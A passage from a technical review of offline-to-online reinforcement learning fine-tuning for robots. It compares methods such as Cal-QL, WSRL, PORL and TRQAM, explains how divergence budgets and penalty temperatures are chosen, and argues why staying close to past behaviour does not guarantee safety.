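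Averaged over 11 tasks, fine-tuning raised Cal-QL's score from 44 to 90, CQL's from 42 to 71 and IQL's from 50 to 69. When Nakamoto and colleagues pretrained with CQL and then switched to unconstrained SAC on a mixture of old and new data, the average fell from 42 to 29, and the score on one kitchen task fell from 71 to zero. Cal-QL helped most with narrow datasets. With varied data, its floor on Q-values almost never took effect, so it behaved like CQL.

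Cal-QL shows that an actor can fine-tune well without a distance penalty, but its critic stays pessimistic throughout online training. The switch to SAC failed, which suggests that removing this pessimism abruptly is dangerous, at least when nothing replaces it.

### WSRL: a warm-up instead of old data

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, removed both the critic's pessimism and the offline data. They first discarded the data without changing the algorithms. On a kitchen task, the performance of CQL and IQL fell almost to zero and never recovered, while that of Cal-QL fell, recovered and then stayed near its starting level.

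The cause was again that the critic's values were too low. In the first new states, the Bellman target uses values for actions the critic was never trained on, and pessimistic training has made those values very low. If the next action is worth −30 but the critic's estimate is −80, the target is −1 + 0.99 × (−80) = −80.2 instead of −30.7. Bootstrapping then spreads the underestimate to earlier steps, just as it spreads overestimates. Training on old data had previously kept the critic's values stable.

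Their method, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), works as follows:

1. Pretrain a policy and critic offline, usually with Cal-QL.
2. Let the frozen policy act for 5,000 steps and store the results.
3. Discard the old data and continue with ordinary SAC, using ten critics, layer normalisation and four updates per step.

The warm-up gives the critic data on what the pretrained policy achieves before the policy starts to change. In simulation, WSRL learned faster than other methods that had no old data, and at least as fast as methods that kept it. Starting the buffer with 5,000 recorded transitions worked less well than starting it with fresh ones. When Zhou and colleagues used Cal-QL instead of SAC after the same warm-up, learning was much slower. The slowdown is evidence against keeping the critic pessimistic during practice, but it doesn't test an actor constraint, because Cal-QL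 has none.

On a physical Franka arm, WSRL raised success at inserting a peg from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 for the warm-up and seven for learning. SERL, with the same 17,000 recorded transitions in its buffer, had no successes after 50 minutes. Under SERL, the arm often drifted to positions outside the data and stopped there. The transitions came from an earlier training run and were of mixed quality, so they contained fewer good examples than a set of demonstrations would.

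WSRL doesn't prevent the initial drop in performance. Zhou and colleagues distinguish "unlearning", a drop from which the policy recovers, from "forgetting", which destroys what it learned in pretraining, and they claim to prevent only forgetting. The Three Regimes results are consistent with this. Where the pretrained policy was good, a warm-up reduced the average worst drop only from 0.399 to 0.394. However, those experiments used one update per step instead of four, which may have been too few for the critic to benefit from the warm-up.

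### Keeping the policy and discarding the critic

If the pretrained critic causes the trouble, an engineer can discard it. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with PORL, a method introduced in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*. PORL first freezes the pretrained policy and uses it, with occasional random actions, to collect data for training a new critic at 16 updates per step. It then updates both with ordinary SAC. PORL also works for policies trained by plain imitation, which have no critic.

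To test the idea, Xiao and colleagues took one pretrained policy for the simulated runner, which scored 48, and paired it with different critics. One came from offline training with Cal-QL, and three came from an online SAC run, taken when that run's own policy scored 12, 42 and 52. With each of the online critics, the pretrained policy improved faster and reached a higher final score than with the offline critic, although the weakest online critic caused an initial drop. After 500,000 online steps, the offline critic still underestimated the value of actions outside the original data. The comparison doesn't count the earlier practice used to train the online critics, which a robot would have to carry out.

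Their next experiment is more useful here, because it adds an actor constraint and leaves the rest of PORL as it was. The actor maximises

E[β log π(a|s) + (1 − β)Q(s,a_π)],

plus SAC's bonus for varied actions, where a comes from the buffer, a_π from the policy, and β sets the strength of the imitation term. This removed the initial drop but could also lower the final score. Imitating only the latest 20,000 transitions gave faster early progress and then a collapse late in training, much as the flow policies of Islam and colleagues collapsed when they continued to imitate their own data. More critic updates made the drop smaller without removing it.

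PORL depends on a reasonable starting policy. It failed on the ball-carrying task and one kitchen task, where pretraining produced very weak policies, and Xiao and colleagues recommend RLPD in such cases. This is consistent with the Three Regimes prediction, since the recordings for those tasks were much better than the policies trained on them.

Flow policies may not need a pretrained critic either. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pretrained only the policy, then briefly warmed up a new critic on the old data. Across five OGBench domains and three Robomimic tasks, the results mostly matched or beat those with a pretrained critic. On one puzzle domain, FQL's success rate rose from below 0.4 to about 0.7. But FQL still penalized moving away from the flow policy during online fine-tuning, so the experiment removed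 only the pretrained critic, not the actor constraint.

### A nearly optimal policy has the most to lose

Most of these tests start from policies that have much room to improve, but *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) started from nearly optimal policies trained on expert data. It tested unconstrained SAC and three methods meant to offer some protection: PROTO, SAC with several pessimistic critics, and policy expansion, which keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained policy and chooses between its actions and those of a new one. Each method lost performance on at least one of two simulated robots.

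When policies of different quality were fine-tuned with SAC, the better ones lost more performance on the runner. On the hopper and the walker, all of them dropped almost to the level of random actions. The drops were temporary, and SAC eventually performed better with pretraining than without it.

Pretraining here used InAC, which restricts the actor to recorded actions but weights them only by value. For the three recorded actions with advantages of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, its target probabilities at λ = 1 are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, however often each appears in the data. After 10,000 SAC updates, the policy had moved towards actions that the offline critic rated highly and InAC had avoided. The constraint had kept the actor away from the critic's errors without correcting them, so removing it exposed the actor to them all at once. Switching from CQL to SAC instead exposes the actor to values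 that are too low.

New states add to the problem because offline training never updated the critic's values there. If an exploratory movement leads to a new state whose value the critic overestimates, bootstrapping also raises the movement's estimated value, and the robot repeats it.

InAC, AWAC and, less reliably, IQL largely prevented these falls when they kept their constraints during online fine-tuning. But they learned slowly, and in some settings SAC performed far better by the end. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the actor constraint, because InAC and IQL also train their critics differently from SAC, but it shows the same trade-off as PORL's imitation term.

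Automatic Jump Start, the paper's proposed method, limits when the unconstrained policy acts instead of how far it may move. In each attempt, an InAC policy controls the first h steps and a SAC policy controls the rest. At first, SAC controls only the end of the attempt, where a mistake has the least time to do harm. A separately trained critic estimates the return of the combined policy, and h shrinks when that estimate improves. Across three robots with three datasets each, the final improvement was similar to SAC's, and the worst drop in performance was only slightly larger than InAC's. With an expert starting policy on the runner, SAC ended up controlling fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps.

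The method assumes that late mistakes do little harm. This is reasonable for a running robot, which earns reward at every step, but less obviously so for a robot inserting a peg, because contact comes at the end and a wrong movement there can jam the arm.

### What the final score leaves out

Papers usually report the score at the end of training, which doesn't show how well the robot performed along the way. In the Cal-QL experiments, CQL and IQL both finished the door task with a score of 88, but they differed in cumulative regret. This measure adds up the shortfall from the best possible performance over all of practice, scaled so that 1 is the worst result. CQL's regret was 0.36 and IQL's was 0.25, so CQL's total shortfall was about 44% larger.

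Cumulative regret can also obscure an early drop in performance. Suppose two methods each get 1,000 attempts, starting from a policy that succeeds 60% of the time. Method A climbs steadily to 90% and fails about 250 times. Method B fails 150 times in a row and then succeeds 95% of the time, for a total of about 193 failures. B has the better final score and lower regret, but it spends its first 150 attempts doing worse than the initial policy, which A never does. In simulation, a failed attempt only loses reward. On hardware, it may also take time to reset or damage a part, and if the robot breaks during attempt 40, B never reaches its 95% success rate.

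Wang and colleagues therefore report the worst return during practice, relative to the starting policy:

(lowest return during practice − starting return) / starting return.

If the reward is given only for success, this would need to be averaged over several attempts, because a single failure gives −100%. Even an unchanging policy that succeeds 65% of the time has about a 99% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

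The stability measure in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by using average returns, but the study evaluated its policies only every 5,000 steps. The peg-insertion arm needed about 3,000 steps of learning after its warm-up, so returns could have fallen and recovered between two evaluations.

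## How the threshold is chosen

Every method that limits policy divergence during online fine-tuning needs a number for how strict the limit is, and an engineer can't try many values when each bad one means hours of failed attempts. AWAC uses a fixed temperature λ in place of the budget ε, and Nair and colleagues list choosing the threshold as a limitation of their method.

### A distance and a price

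The budget ε is a distance, measured in nats if the divergence is KL. The penalty weight α is the gain in estimated value needed to justify one more unit of distance. With a KL penalty, α equals λ and is measured in units of reward per nat. A given α corresponds to a fixed distance only if the differences in value between actions stay the same.

In the example with three recorded actions, the probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the advantages −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose an engineer charges −2 instead of −1 for every step with the drawer closed. The advantages double, and the exponential weights become

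exp(2A/λ) = exp(A/(λ/2)).

Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving λ. If λ stays at 1 when the rewards double, the policy's divergence from the data rises from 0.30 to 1.06 nats and the third action's probability rises from 34% to 66%, although the task is the same. A divergence budget of 0.30 nats would give the same policy before and after the doubling, because the λ that meets the budget doubles along with the rewards.

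The critic can cause the same kind of change while it learns, even if nobody touches the rewards. Dong, Lee and colleagues derive how the divergence grows as the temperature falls. With b = 1/λ,

dD_KL(π\*‖π_ref)/db = b × Var[Q],

where the variance is over actions from π\*. The same λ therefore allows a large departure where the critic's values vary widely and almost none where they are similar. If the three advantages were a tenth as large, λ = 1 would allow only about 0.002 nats.

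### Tuning by trial

The most direct method is to train with several settings, run each policy on the task and keep the best. Measured returns don't depend on the critic, so they aren't distorted when it overrates an action. But the search takes a lot of compute. Dong, Lee and colleagues adopted settings for six earlier methods from a search over ten OGBench domains, which tried 6 to 20 settings per method and took about 32,000 GPU-hours.

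They tried eight budgets for their own method on two tasks per domain, running each combination twice. If all 32 runs included the usual 500,000 online steps, the total was 16 million steps per domain. A robot that completes 400 steps a minute would need about four weeks of continuous practice.

Small numbers of trials can also mislead. Suppose eight settings all succeed 60% of the time and an engineer tests each one 20 times. The best of the eight will appear to succeed about 75% of the time by luck. Reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 350 trials of each policy.

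In *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jing and colleagues adjust the constraint's strength automatically during offline training, which avoids a separate search for each dataset. With a single configuration, their method improved normalised scores by an average of 35% over the baseline across 39 D4RL datasets and beat methods tuned for each dataset. These results are for fixed data, whereas during online fine-tuning the right strength also depends on what the robot has learned so far.

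### Loosening on a schedule

A simple way to allow for learning is to lower the penalty weight as practice continues. Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, fine-tune TD3+BC policies this way. After n online steps, the weight of the imitation term is

α = 0.4 × 0.5^(n/245,000),

so it falls from 0.4 to 0.2 over the run. With the weight halved, the same critic slope moves the actor twice as far from the recorded action. The online buffer starts with 5,000 steps from the pretrained policy and contains no old data, so the penalty holds the policy close to the robot's own recent actions.

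Fine-tuning on 12 D4RL datasets caused few severe drops in score. The exception was the hopper with mixed medium and expert data, which took almost the whole run to stabilise. On the hopper's medium data, the score rose from 57 to 94. Beeson and Montana did not repeat the runs with a constant α, so the results don't show how much decaying α contributed.

Their offline experiments are better evidence that timing matters. They trained for a million steps at α = 0.4, then froze the critic and trained only the actor for another 250,000 steps at α = 0.08. On the hopper's medium data, this raised the score from 57 to 100, whereas training at α = 0.08 from the start gave 15. Continuing to train the critic in the second phase did no harm on that dataset, but on the walker's mixed data it reduced the score from 113 to 4. A weight that works with a trained, frozen critic can therefore fail badly while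 the actor and critic are still training together.

Beeson and Montana chose the fivefold reduction after trying several values on two hopper datasets. They then applied it to the other datasets, where it lowered the score from 102 to 69 on the hopper's mixed data and from 92 to 63 on the runner's. After seeing such results, they went back to α = 0.4 for three datasets. They acknowledge that this kind of tuning is unrealistic where online trials are limited.

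The schedule depends only on the number of steps, which may have little to do with what the critic has learned. If the drawer robot spends its first 100,000 steps on forward movements, α falls by a quarter, but the critic still has no data on sideways sweeps. An earlier method, REDQ+AdaptiveBC, adjusts the cloning weight according to online returns instead. Returns reflect real performance, but the method can tighten the limit only after performance has dropped. Beeson and Montana decided against it because it requires an ensemble of critics and knowledge of the task.

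### A different limit in each state

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Train Once, Get a Family*, argue against using the same setting in every state, because the quality of recorded behaviour varies between states. They prove that for any average budget ε, there is a set of per-state budgets under which the best policy does at least as well as the best policy under the average budget. This result is weaker than it sounds because, if the per-state budgets must average ε, any policy that meets them also meets the average budget, and so can at most match the best policy under that budget.

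When the critic is correct, giving each state its own budget can lower the expected advantage. Suppose half the states have the three advantages above, and the other half have advantages a tenth as large. A single λ of 1 gives divergences of 0.30 and 0.002 nats, respectively, and an average expected advantage of 0.28. A budget of 0.15 nats in every state keeps the average divergence the same but lowers the average expected advantage to 0.22, because it allows less change in the states where change helps most.

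Critic error is a better reason to vary the limit between states. In the maze of hallways and rooms, the rooms required a low temperature, but using it in the hallways would have let small critic errors determine the policy there. A state-dependent limit could prevent this if there were a way to tell where the critic was reliable.

FamO2O, a method by Wang, Yang and colleagues, uses the critic to set the limit. During pretraining, the policy network receives randomly drawn values of 1/λ as an extra input and learns a family of policies from cautious to aggressive. During online fine-tuning, a second network selects 1/λ for each state to maximise the Q-value of the resulting action. This significantly improved both AWAC and IQL on D4RL. But if the critic overrates an action, the second network will select whatever value of 1/λ leads to it, which loosens the limit where it should protect the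 robot. Wang, Yang and colleagues recognise this risk and report that it matters less if the permitted range excludes extreme values, so an engineer still has to choose the range.

Li, Xiao and colleagues, in *State Proficiency-Based Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compare the policy with an earlier one. Their method keeps TD3+BC's imitation term at a fixed weight in states where

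Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, π_old(s)),

and drops it everywhere else. For states from the original data, π_old is the frozen pretrained policy. For states from practice, it is the best policy so far. The aim is to preserve what the policy already does well and let it change freely where it does badly.

Here an overrated action makes the policy look better than it is, so the imitation term stays, the opposite of the effect in FamO2O. Li, Xiao and colleagues worry that this makes training too cautious, so they add a second test that drops the term if Q(s,π(s)) is below a separate estimate of the state's average value. Underestimates seem more dangerous for a physical robot. If the critic underrates a sound action, the term disappears and the actor follows the critic without limit, possibly in a state where neither has had much training.

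In 300,000 online steps, the method raised the score on the hopper's random data from 8.5 to 97.7, while the best of five other offline-to-online methods reached 39.5. But on the walker's random data, its score fell from 4.2 to 0.2, while all five other methods improved.

*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) also gives each state its own coefficient, but it applies the penalty only to recorded actions with high estimated quality. If the estimates are right, this avoids holding the policy close to bad actions.

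### Individual samples and disagreeing critics

Li, Xiao and colleagues apply a stricter standard to samples collected online than to offline data. *From Static Constraints to Dynamic Adaptation* argues that a sample's origin is a misleading guide to how tightly to constrain it, because the behaviour in the data changes during fine-tuning. Its method, DARE, relaxes the constraint on each sample according to how consistent the sample is with a model of behaviour.

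Suppose the old actions centre on 0 and the new policy's actions on 0.3, both with a spread of 0.1. If the robot now takes an action of 0.1, that action is about 4.5 times as likely under the old behaviour as under the new policy. A consistency test would therefore group it with the old recordings, even though it is new. This signal depends on how well the behaviour model fits. It also can't distinguish improvements from mistakes, because a better way of pulling the handle and a sweep that jams the arm can differ equally from the demonstrations.

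*TRACER* (Zhang and Yang) compares old data with new experience and gives each region of states and actions a trust weight. The weight depends on how well the old data cover the region, how much old and new rewards and transitions disagree, and how uncertain that comparison is. It controls how much the algorithm relies on old data, not how far the policy may move. Observed rewards are harder to distort than a critic's estimates, but the robot has to visit a region before it can compare old and new data there. The theory covers problems with a finite set of states, where exactly the same situation recurs.

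Disagreement between critics provides a signal before the robot has tried an action. Ziakas, Russo and Bose (2026), in *Aligning Flow Map Policies with Optimal Q-Guidance*, train a policy that turns noise into an action in a single step. Its training target is

a_off + η ∇Q/‖∇Q‖,

where a_off is the frozen pretrained policy's action for the same noise and η is a radius. Dividing the gradient by its own length means that a steeper critic no longer moves the policy further, as it does in TD3+BC. The radius shrinks when two critics disagree:

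η = 1/(1 + kd), where d = |Q₁ − Q₂| / (average of |Q₁ − Q₂| over the batch).

With k = 1, a sample with average disagreement gets a radius of 0.5, and one with three times the average gets 0.25. Because d is relative, the radii stay the same if the critics' disagreement grows tenfold on every sample. The critics also learn from the same data and targets, so they may agree and both be wrong. For example, both could give the sideways sweep a value of −10. And if the critic's value is almost flat near an action, the target still moves by nearly the full radius, in a direction that may be mostly noise.

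Over 12 simulated tasks, the method's interquartile mean success rate (the average of the middle half of the results) was 91%, compared with 75% for MVP, which imitates the best of several samples. The two methods use different training targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive radius. Ziakas and colleagues note that their method depends on an accurate critic that is roughly linear around each action.

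### Letting the program find λ

Dual descent starts from a budget and adjusts λ until the policy meets it. After each update, the program estimates the divergence D and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + c(D − ε)),

where c is a small step size. BEAR adjusts its penalty weight in the same way, raising it when the policy is over budget and lowering it when there is room left. Doubling all rewards now simply leads to a λ twice as large, and the policy stays the same.

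Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching (TRQAM), by Dong, Lee and colleagues, applies this rule to QAM. Computing the KL divergence between two flow policies' actions is computationally demanding, so TRQAM uses the path-space KL for D. This is the divergence between the whole sequences of points that the pretrained and fine-tuned policies pass through as they turn noise into an action. Two policies can reach the same action by different paths, so the path-space KL is never smaller than the divergence between their actions. Limiting the path-space KL therefore also limits the action divergence.

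The estimate takes four steps:

1. The sampler adds fresh noise at each of its ten steps. From a point x_t at time t, a step of length h = 0.1 leads to a Gaussian with mean x_t + h(2v(x_t,t) − x_t/t) and variance 2h(1−t)/t, where v is the network's output.
2. The pretrained network v_G and the fine-tuned network v_θ produce Gaussians with the same variance, and their means differ by 2h(v_θ − v_G).
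3. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which is h‖v_θ − v_G‖² t/(1−t).
4. Adding this up along each path and averaging over the batch gives

D̂ = average of Σ h × t/(1−t) × ‖v_θ(x_t,t) − v_G(x_t,t)‖².

If an action has one coordinate and the two networks' outputs differ by 0.5 at every sampling step, D̂ is about 0.48 nats. Almost half of it comes from the last step, where the sampler adds the least noise. Training already computes these differences, so the estimate adds almost no computation. The program smooths the estimate with a running average and then updates λ with c = 0.01.

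With a budget of 0.5 nats, the measured path-space KL differed from the target by 5% on average across ten OGBench tasks. Fixing the temperature λ instead makes the KL much less predictable. On three two-dimensional toy problems, QAM's path-space KL ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 nats at λ = 1/3 and from 4.3 to 7.9 nats at λ = 1/30. Raising λ from 1 to 10 barely changed it.

### Why λ is inside the sampler

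QAM treats fine-tuning as a control problem. Training adds a steering term u to the pretrained sampling process and pays a cost of ½∫‖u‖²dt for it. TRQAM scales the effect of u so that, by Girsanov's theorem on random processes that differ only in their drift,

path-space KL = E[∫‖u‖²dt]/(2λ).

The penalty for steering is then exactly λ times the path-space KL, so the objective is E[Q] − λ × path-space KL. This is the form required for dual descent, with λ as the penalty per nat. The training target, v_G(x_t,t) + g_t(1−t)/(λt), divides the critic's gradient g_t by λ at every step. For the same gradients, doubling λ halves the change to the network's output and divides the path-space KL by four.

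The alternative is to leave QAM's target unchanged and add λD̂ to the loss as an external penalty. Dong, Lee and colleagues tested this on Robomimic's lifting and can-moving tasks with a budget of 0.1 nats. With the external penalty, the path-space KL drifted well above the budget and success fell, while TRQAM stayed close to the budget. They explain that a strong critic can outweigh a penalty that is only another term in the loss.

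The two loss formulas suggest another reason. With ten sampling steps, minimising QAM's loss plus the external penalty multiplies the change in the network's output by 1/(1 + λ/20). A penalty weight of 1 shrinks the change by only 5%, and halving the change takes a weight of 20. Inside the sampler, raising λ from 1 to 2 halves it. A faster update for the external weight might have closed some of the gap. Both versions clearly outperformed QAM with a fixed λ on two OGBench tasks, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from adjusting the strength at all.

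### Results across fifty tasks

TRQAM's success rate varies widely between domains, which its average over the 50 OGBench tasks does not show. The table gives offline success rates in per cent, each averaged over five tasks and eight runs. The fourth column shows results with a budget of 0.5 nats in every domain instead of one chosen for each domain.

| Domain | Chosen ε | TRQAM, chosen ε | TRQAM, ε = 0.5 | QAM, fixed λ | DSRL |
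|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 1.0 | 89 | 89 | 62 | 53 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0.5 | 41 | 41 | 29 | 1 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 0.5 | 84 | 84 | 64 | 53 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 0.5 | 36 | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| Scene with several objects | 0.5 | 79 | 79 | 64 | 80 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 2.0 | 100 | 97 | 15 | 100 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 4.0 | 99 | 62 | 1 | 61 |
| Two cubes | 0.5 | 81 | 81 | 71 | 72 |
| Three cubes | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 19 | 34 |
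| Four cubes | 1.0 | 19 | 14 | 18 | 9 |
| Average | | 68 | 63 | 35 | 46 |

QAM's temperature was also chosen as the best of several values for each domain, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its lower scores. TRQAM still reaches 63% with a single budget for all tasks, which is strong evidence that a budget transfers between tasks better than a temperature does.

QAM collapsed on Robomimic's can-moving task at more than one temperature. Dong, Lee and colleagues tried six temperatures for QAM and eight settings for a variant that adds a small correction to each action. Most of these 14 configurations collapsed on that task and on the lifting task, while TRQAM remained stable at all six budgets from 0.01 to 1.5 nats.

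### How much damage a critic error can do

Dong, Lee and colleagues explain these collapses with their lemma on critic error. The lemma gives an exponential bound on the total variation, which is the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any set of actions. This bound soon exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation.

The lemma's other bound, 2δ/λ nats for a critic error of at most δ, leads to a slower-growing limit. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(D_KL/2), which here is √(δ/λ). The exact worst case is smaller still. It occurs when the critic overrates one set of actions by δ and underrates all the others by δ. If the correct policy gives that set a probability p, the mistaken policy gives it

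p e^x / (p e^x + (1−p) e^(−x)), with x = δ/λ.

The difference between this and p is largest at p = 1/(1 + e^x), where it equals (e^x − 1)/(e^x + 1).

| δ/λ | Exponential bound | √(δ/λ) | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 3.19 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 201 | 1.73 | 0.91 |

The worst possible damage grows roughly in proportion to δ/λ at first and then levels off. A low temperature is still risky, because at δ/λ = 3 an unlucky pattern of errors can move 91% of the probability. Large policy errors are possible under the lemma, but they don't necessarily occur.

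The lemma also doesn't account for a training loss above 10²⁰. It describes the exact target policy π\*, whose probabilities always sum to 1, whereas QAM trains a network with the critic's gradient. That gradient can be extremely large in places even if the critic is accurate to within δ everywhere. Very large gradients are therefore a more likely cause of the collapse than the errors the lemma covers.

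One experiment tested the effect of critic error more directly by cutting the number of critics from ten to two. Average success on ten tasks fell from 73% to 69% for TRQAM and from 37% to 30% for QAM. TRQAM's smaller decline fits the idea that a budget limits the effect of critic errors, but the two declines differ by only three points.

### The budget is still a choice

Dual descent finds the λ that meets a budget ε, but someone has to choose ε. Dong, Lee and colleagues swept it from 0.5 to 4 nats in steps of 0.5. On two humanoid maze tasks and two cube tasks, success changed smoothly with ε and was highest with tight budgets. On the 4×4 puzzle, however, success rose steadily with the budget. The researchers attribute this to the puzzle's large number of states, though they did not vary that number separately.

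The best budget may lie outside the range tested, because five domains in the table use the smallest value in the sweep throughout and the 4×4 puzzle uses the largest. On Robomimic, where the sweep went lower, the chosen budget was 0.1 nats for two tasks and 0.5 for the third. The chosen budgets differ by a factor of 40 across the two benchmarks. A nat has no fixed relation to force or distance, so an engineer cannot derive ε from a robot's physical limits.

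The right budget can also change when online fine-tuning begins. In the giant ant maze, a budget of 0.5 nats gave the most stable offline training but slow improvement online. Raising it to 3.0 at the start of fine-tuning brought success on one task to about 98%, while 4.0 made the results much more variable. Dong, Lee and colleagues chose 3.0 by comparing online learning curves, so the choice again depended on trial runs.

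One drawback of meeting a budget exactly is that the policy tends to use the whole budget even if the critic's estimates are useless. Dual descent adjusts λ using only the distance the policy has moved, so it lowers λ whenever the policy is under budget, whether or not the critic is right. Suppose the three recorded actions are equally good, but the critic's errors give them advantages of −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. In a problem made up of such states, a budget of 0.30 nats drives λ down to 0.1 and raises the third action's probability from 10% to 34%. With λ fixed at 1, the policy would hardly have moved.

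The path-space KL can also overstate how much the actions have changed. In one test on toy problems, the divergence between actions was at least about 40% of the path-space KL, but in another it was as low as 23%. The same budget can therefore allow quite different changes in behaviour. The step size c also matters, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut average success on ten tasks from 73% to 62%. The largest drop was in the giant ant maze, from 48% to 4%.

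*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, a later method by some of the same researchers, shows how much a better critic can add. By default it keeps TRQAM's budget and λ update, but it replaces the step-by-step backward pass with a scaling of the critic's gradient and penalises the critic's value at the policy's own actions. Average success on the same 50 tasks rose from 68% to 75%, although success fell from 99% to 85% on the 4×4 puzzle and from 81% to 58% with two cubes. On the two cube domains where the paper compares ways of training the critic, the value penalty worked best, while a ReBRAC-style penalty on the distance between actions made little difference.

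Dong, Lee and colleagues list the choice of ε as one of TRQAM's limitations and suggest adjusting it automatically from a training signal. This could be a signal that other methods already use, such as returns, critic disagreement or consistency with past behaviour, but each would introduce its own errors into the choice of ε.

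## Why staying close to past behaviour does not make a robot safe

A divergence budget ε limits how much the policy's action choices may change in each state. But harm depends on where those actions take the robot, and a long series of slightly changed actions can take it somewhere quite different. Returns are also a poor measure of harm, since a robot can lose half its success rate without damaging anything, or work faster while hitting the table more often.

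### How small differences add up over an attempt

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup along a table for 200 steps. In the recorded behaviour, the hand also moves sideways at each step by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1 mm, and nothing corrects the drift. After 200 steps, the drift has a standard deviation of about 14 mm. If the edge of the table is 44 mm to the right, the cup ends up beyond it in about one attempt in 1,000.

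Fine-tuning now shifts the average sideways movement at each step by 0.14 mm to the right. By the formula for a shifted Gaussian, x²/(2σ²), the divergence is only 0.01 nats per step. The change is too small to notice in a single step, but the shifts all point the same way and add up to 28 mm. As a result, the cup ends up beyond the edge in about 14% of attempts.

The same accounting works for any task. The probability of a whole attempt under π is

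P_π = ρ(s₀) × Π π(a_t|s_t) p(s_(t+1)|s_t,a_t),

where ρ is the probability of the starting state and p the probability of each next state. The physics is the same under both policies, so ρ and p cancel when we divide P_π by P_ref. Taking the logarithm and averaging over attempts made by π leaves

D_KL(P_π‖P_ref) = Σ E[D_KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t))].

At 0.01 nats per step, 200 steps therefore give 2 nats. Let q be the probability of some harmful event during an attempt under the reference policy, and p its probability under the new one. Sorting attempts into those with and without the event can't increase the divergence, so

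p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ 2.

For q = 0.001, the largest p that satisfies this is about 0.39. The table shows how the limit on p rises with the length of the attempt.

| Steps at 0.01 nats each | Total divergence, nats | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 691 | 6.91 | 1 |

These are the worst cases the bound allows, not forecasts. A policy would reach 0.39 only if all its divergence went into making the harmful event more likely, and training does not push the actor towards that unless the critic overrates the event or the reward favours it. The drifting cup reached 14% with the same 2 nats. Other tasks can come closer to the bound. If the reference policy makes a jamming movement with a probability of five in a million at each step, the chance of a jam in 200 steps is 0.1%. A limit of 0.01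 nats per step lets the probability rise to 0.2% per step, which raises the chance of at least one jam to 33%.

Robot methods often allow much more divergence. The smallest budget chosen for TRQAM was 0.1 nats per decision, or 20 nats over 200 decisions, so the bound would not rule out a probability of 1. The total also depends on divergence in the states that the new policy visits, whereas training usually averages divergence over stored states, where it may be smaller. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, advise people who fine-tune language models to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token, for much the same reason.

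Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observed this kind of drift in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The reward put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step still pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore compared penalties on actions with penalties on the occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency of each state and action:

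μ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) E[Σ γᵗ 1(s_t = s, a_t = a)].

Each policy's score measured the patients' health. The reference policy scored −72.6 thousand, the best policy with a KL penalty on actions −73.4 thousand, the best with a KL penalty on occupancy −48.9 thousand, and the policy with no penalty −599 thousand. In a traffic simulator, however, the action penalty did almost as well as the occupancy penalty, so limiting actions is sometimes enough. Measuring occupancy also requires an extra network that learns to tell the two policies' states apart. If the reference visits harmful states, a policy that matches its occupancy will visit them too.

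### A limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, makes harm part of the problem. Each state and action has a cost c(s,a), for example 1 for hitting a wall and 0 otherwise, and the task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t,a_t)] ≤ d.

This cost limit does not depend on earlier behaviour. A policy may do something no demonstrator did if the cost stays low, and a policy that copies the reference perfectly still violates the limit if the reference does.

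The cost budget d limits the average cost per attempt. If a collision ends the attempt and we ignore discounting, d = 0.1 allows a collision in one attempt out of ten. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a stricter limit, under which the total cost must be zero. In both cases, someone has to define the cost, and the robot has to learn which actions lead to it, preferably without trying every unsafe action.

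### Unsafe recordings

If one recorded attempt in ten slams the hook into the drawer, a policy with zero divergence from the data also slams it in about one attempt in ten. Weighting the recordings by value may make this worse. The drawer task's reward depends only on whether the drawer is open, so a violent pull that opens it two steps sooner gets a higher weight than a gentle one. *From Prior to Pro* (2026), which fine-tunes pretrained policies for physical robots, warns that the resulting policies may inherit biases from their datasets.

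Staying close to the data can favour safe behaviour if the data are filtered first. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) does this by training IQL only on transitions that it classes as persistently safe. But this filter needs recorded costs, and a dataset of careful demonstrations contains no failures from which to learn what is dangerous. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation* addresses the lack of failures by adding a written description of the safety constraint.

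### An imitator is not the demonstrator

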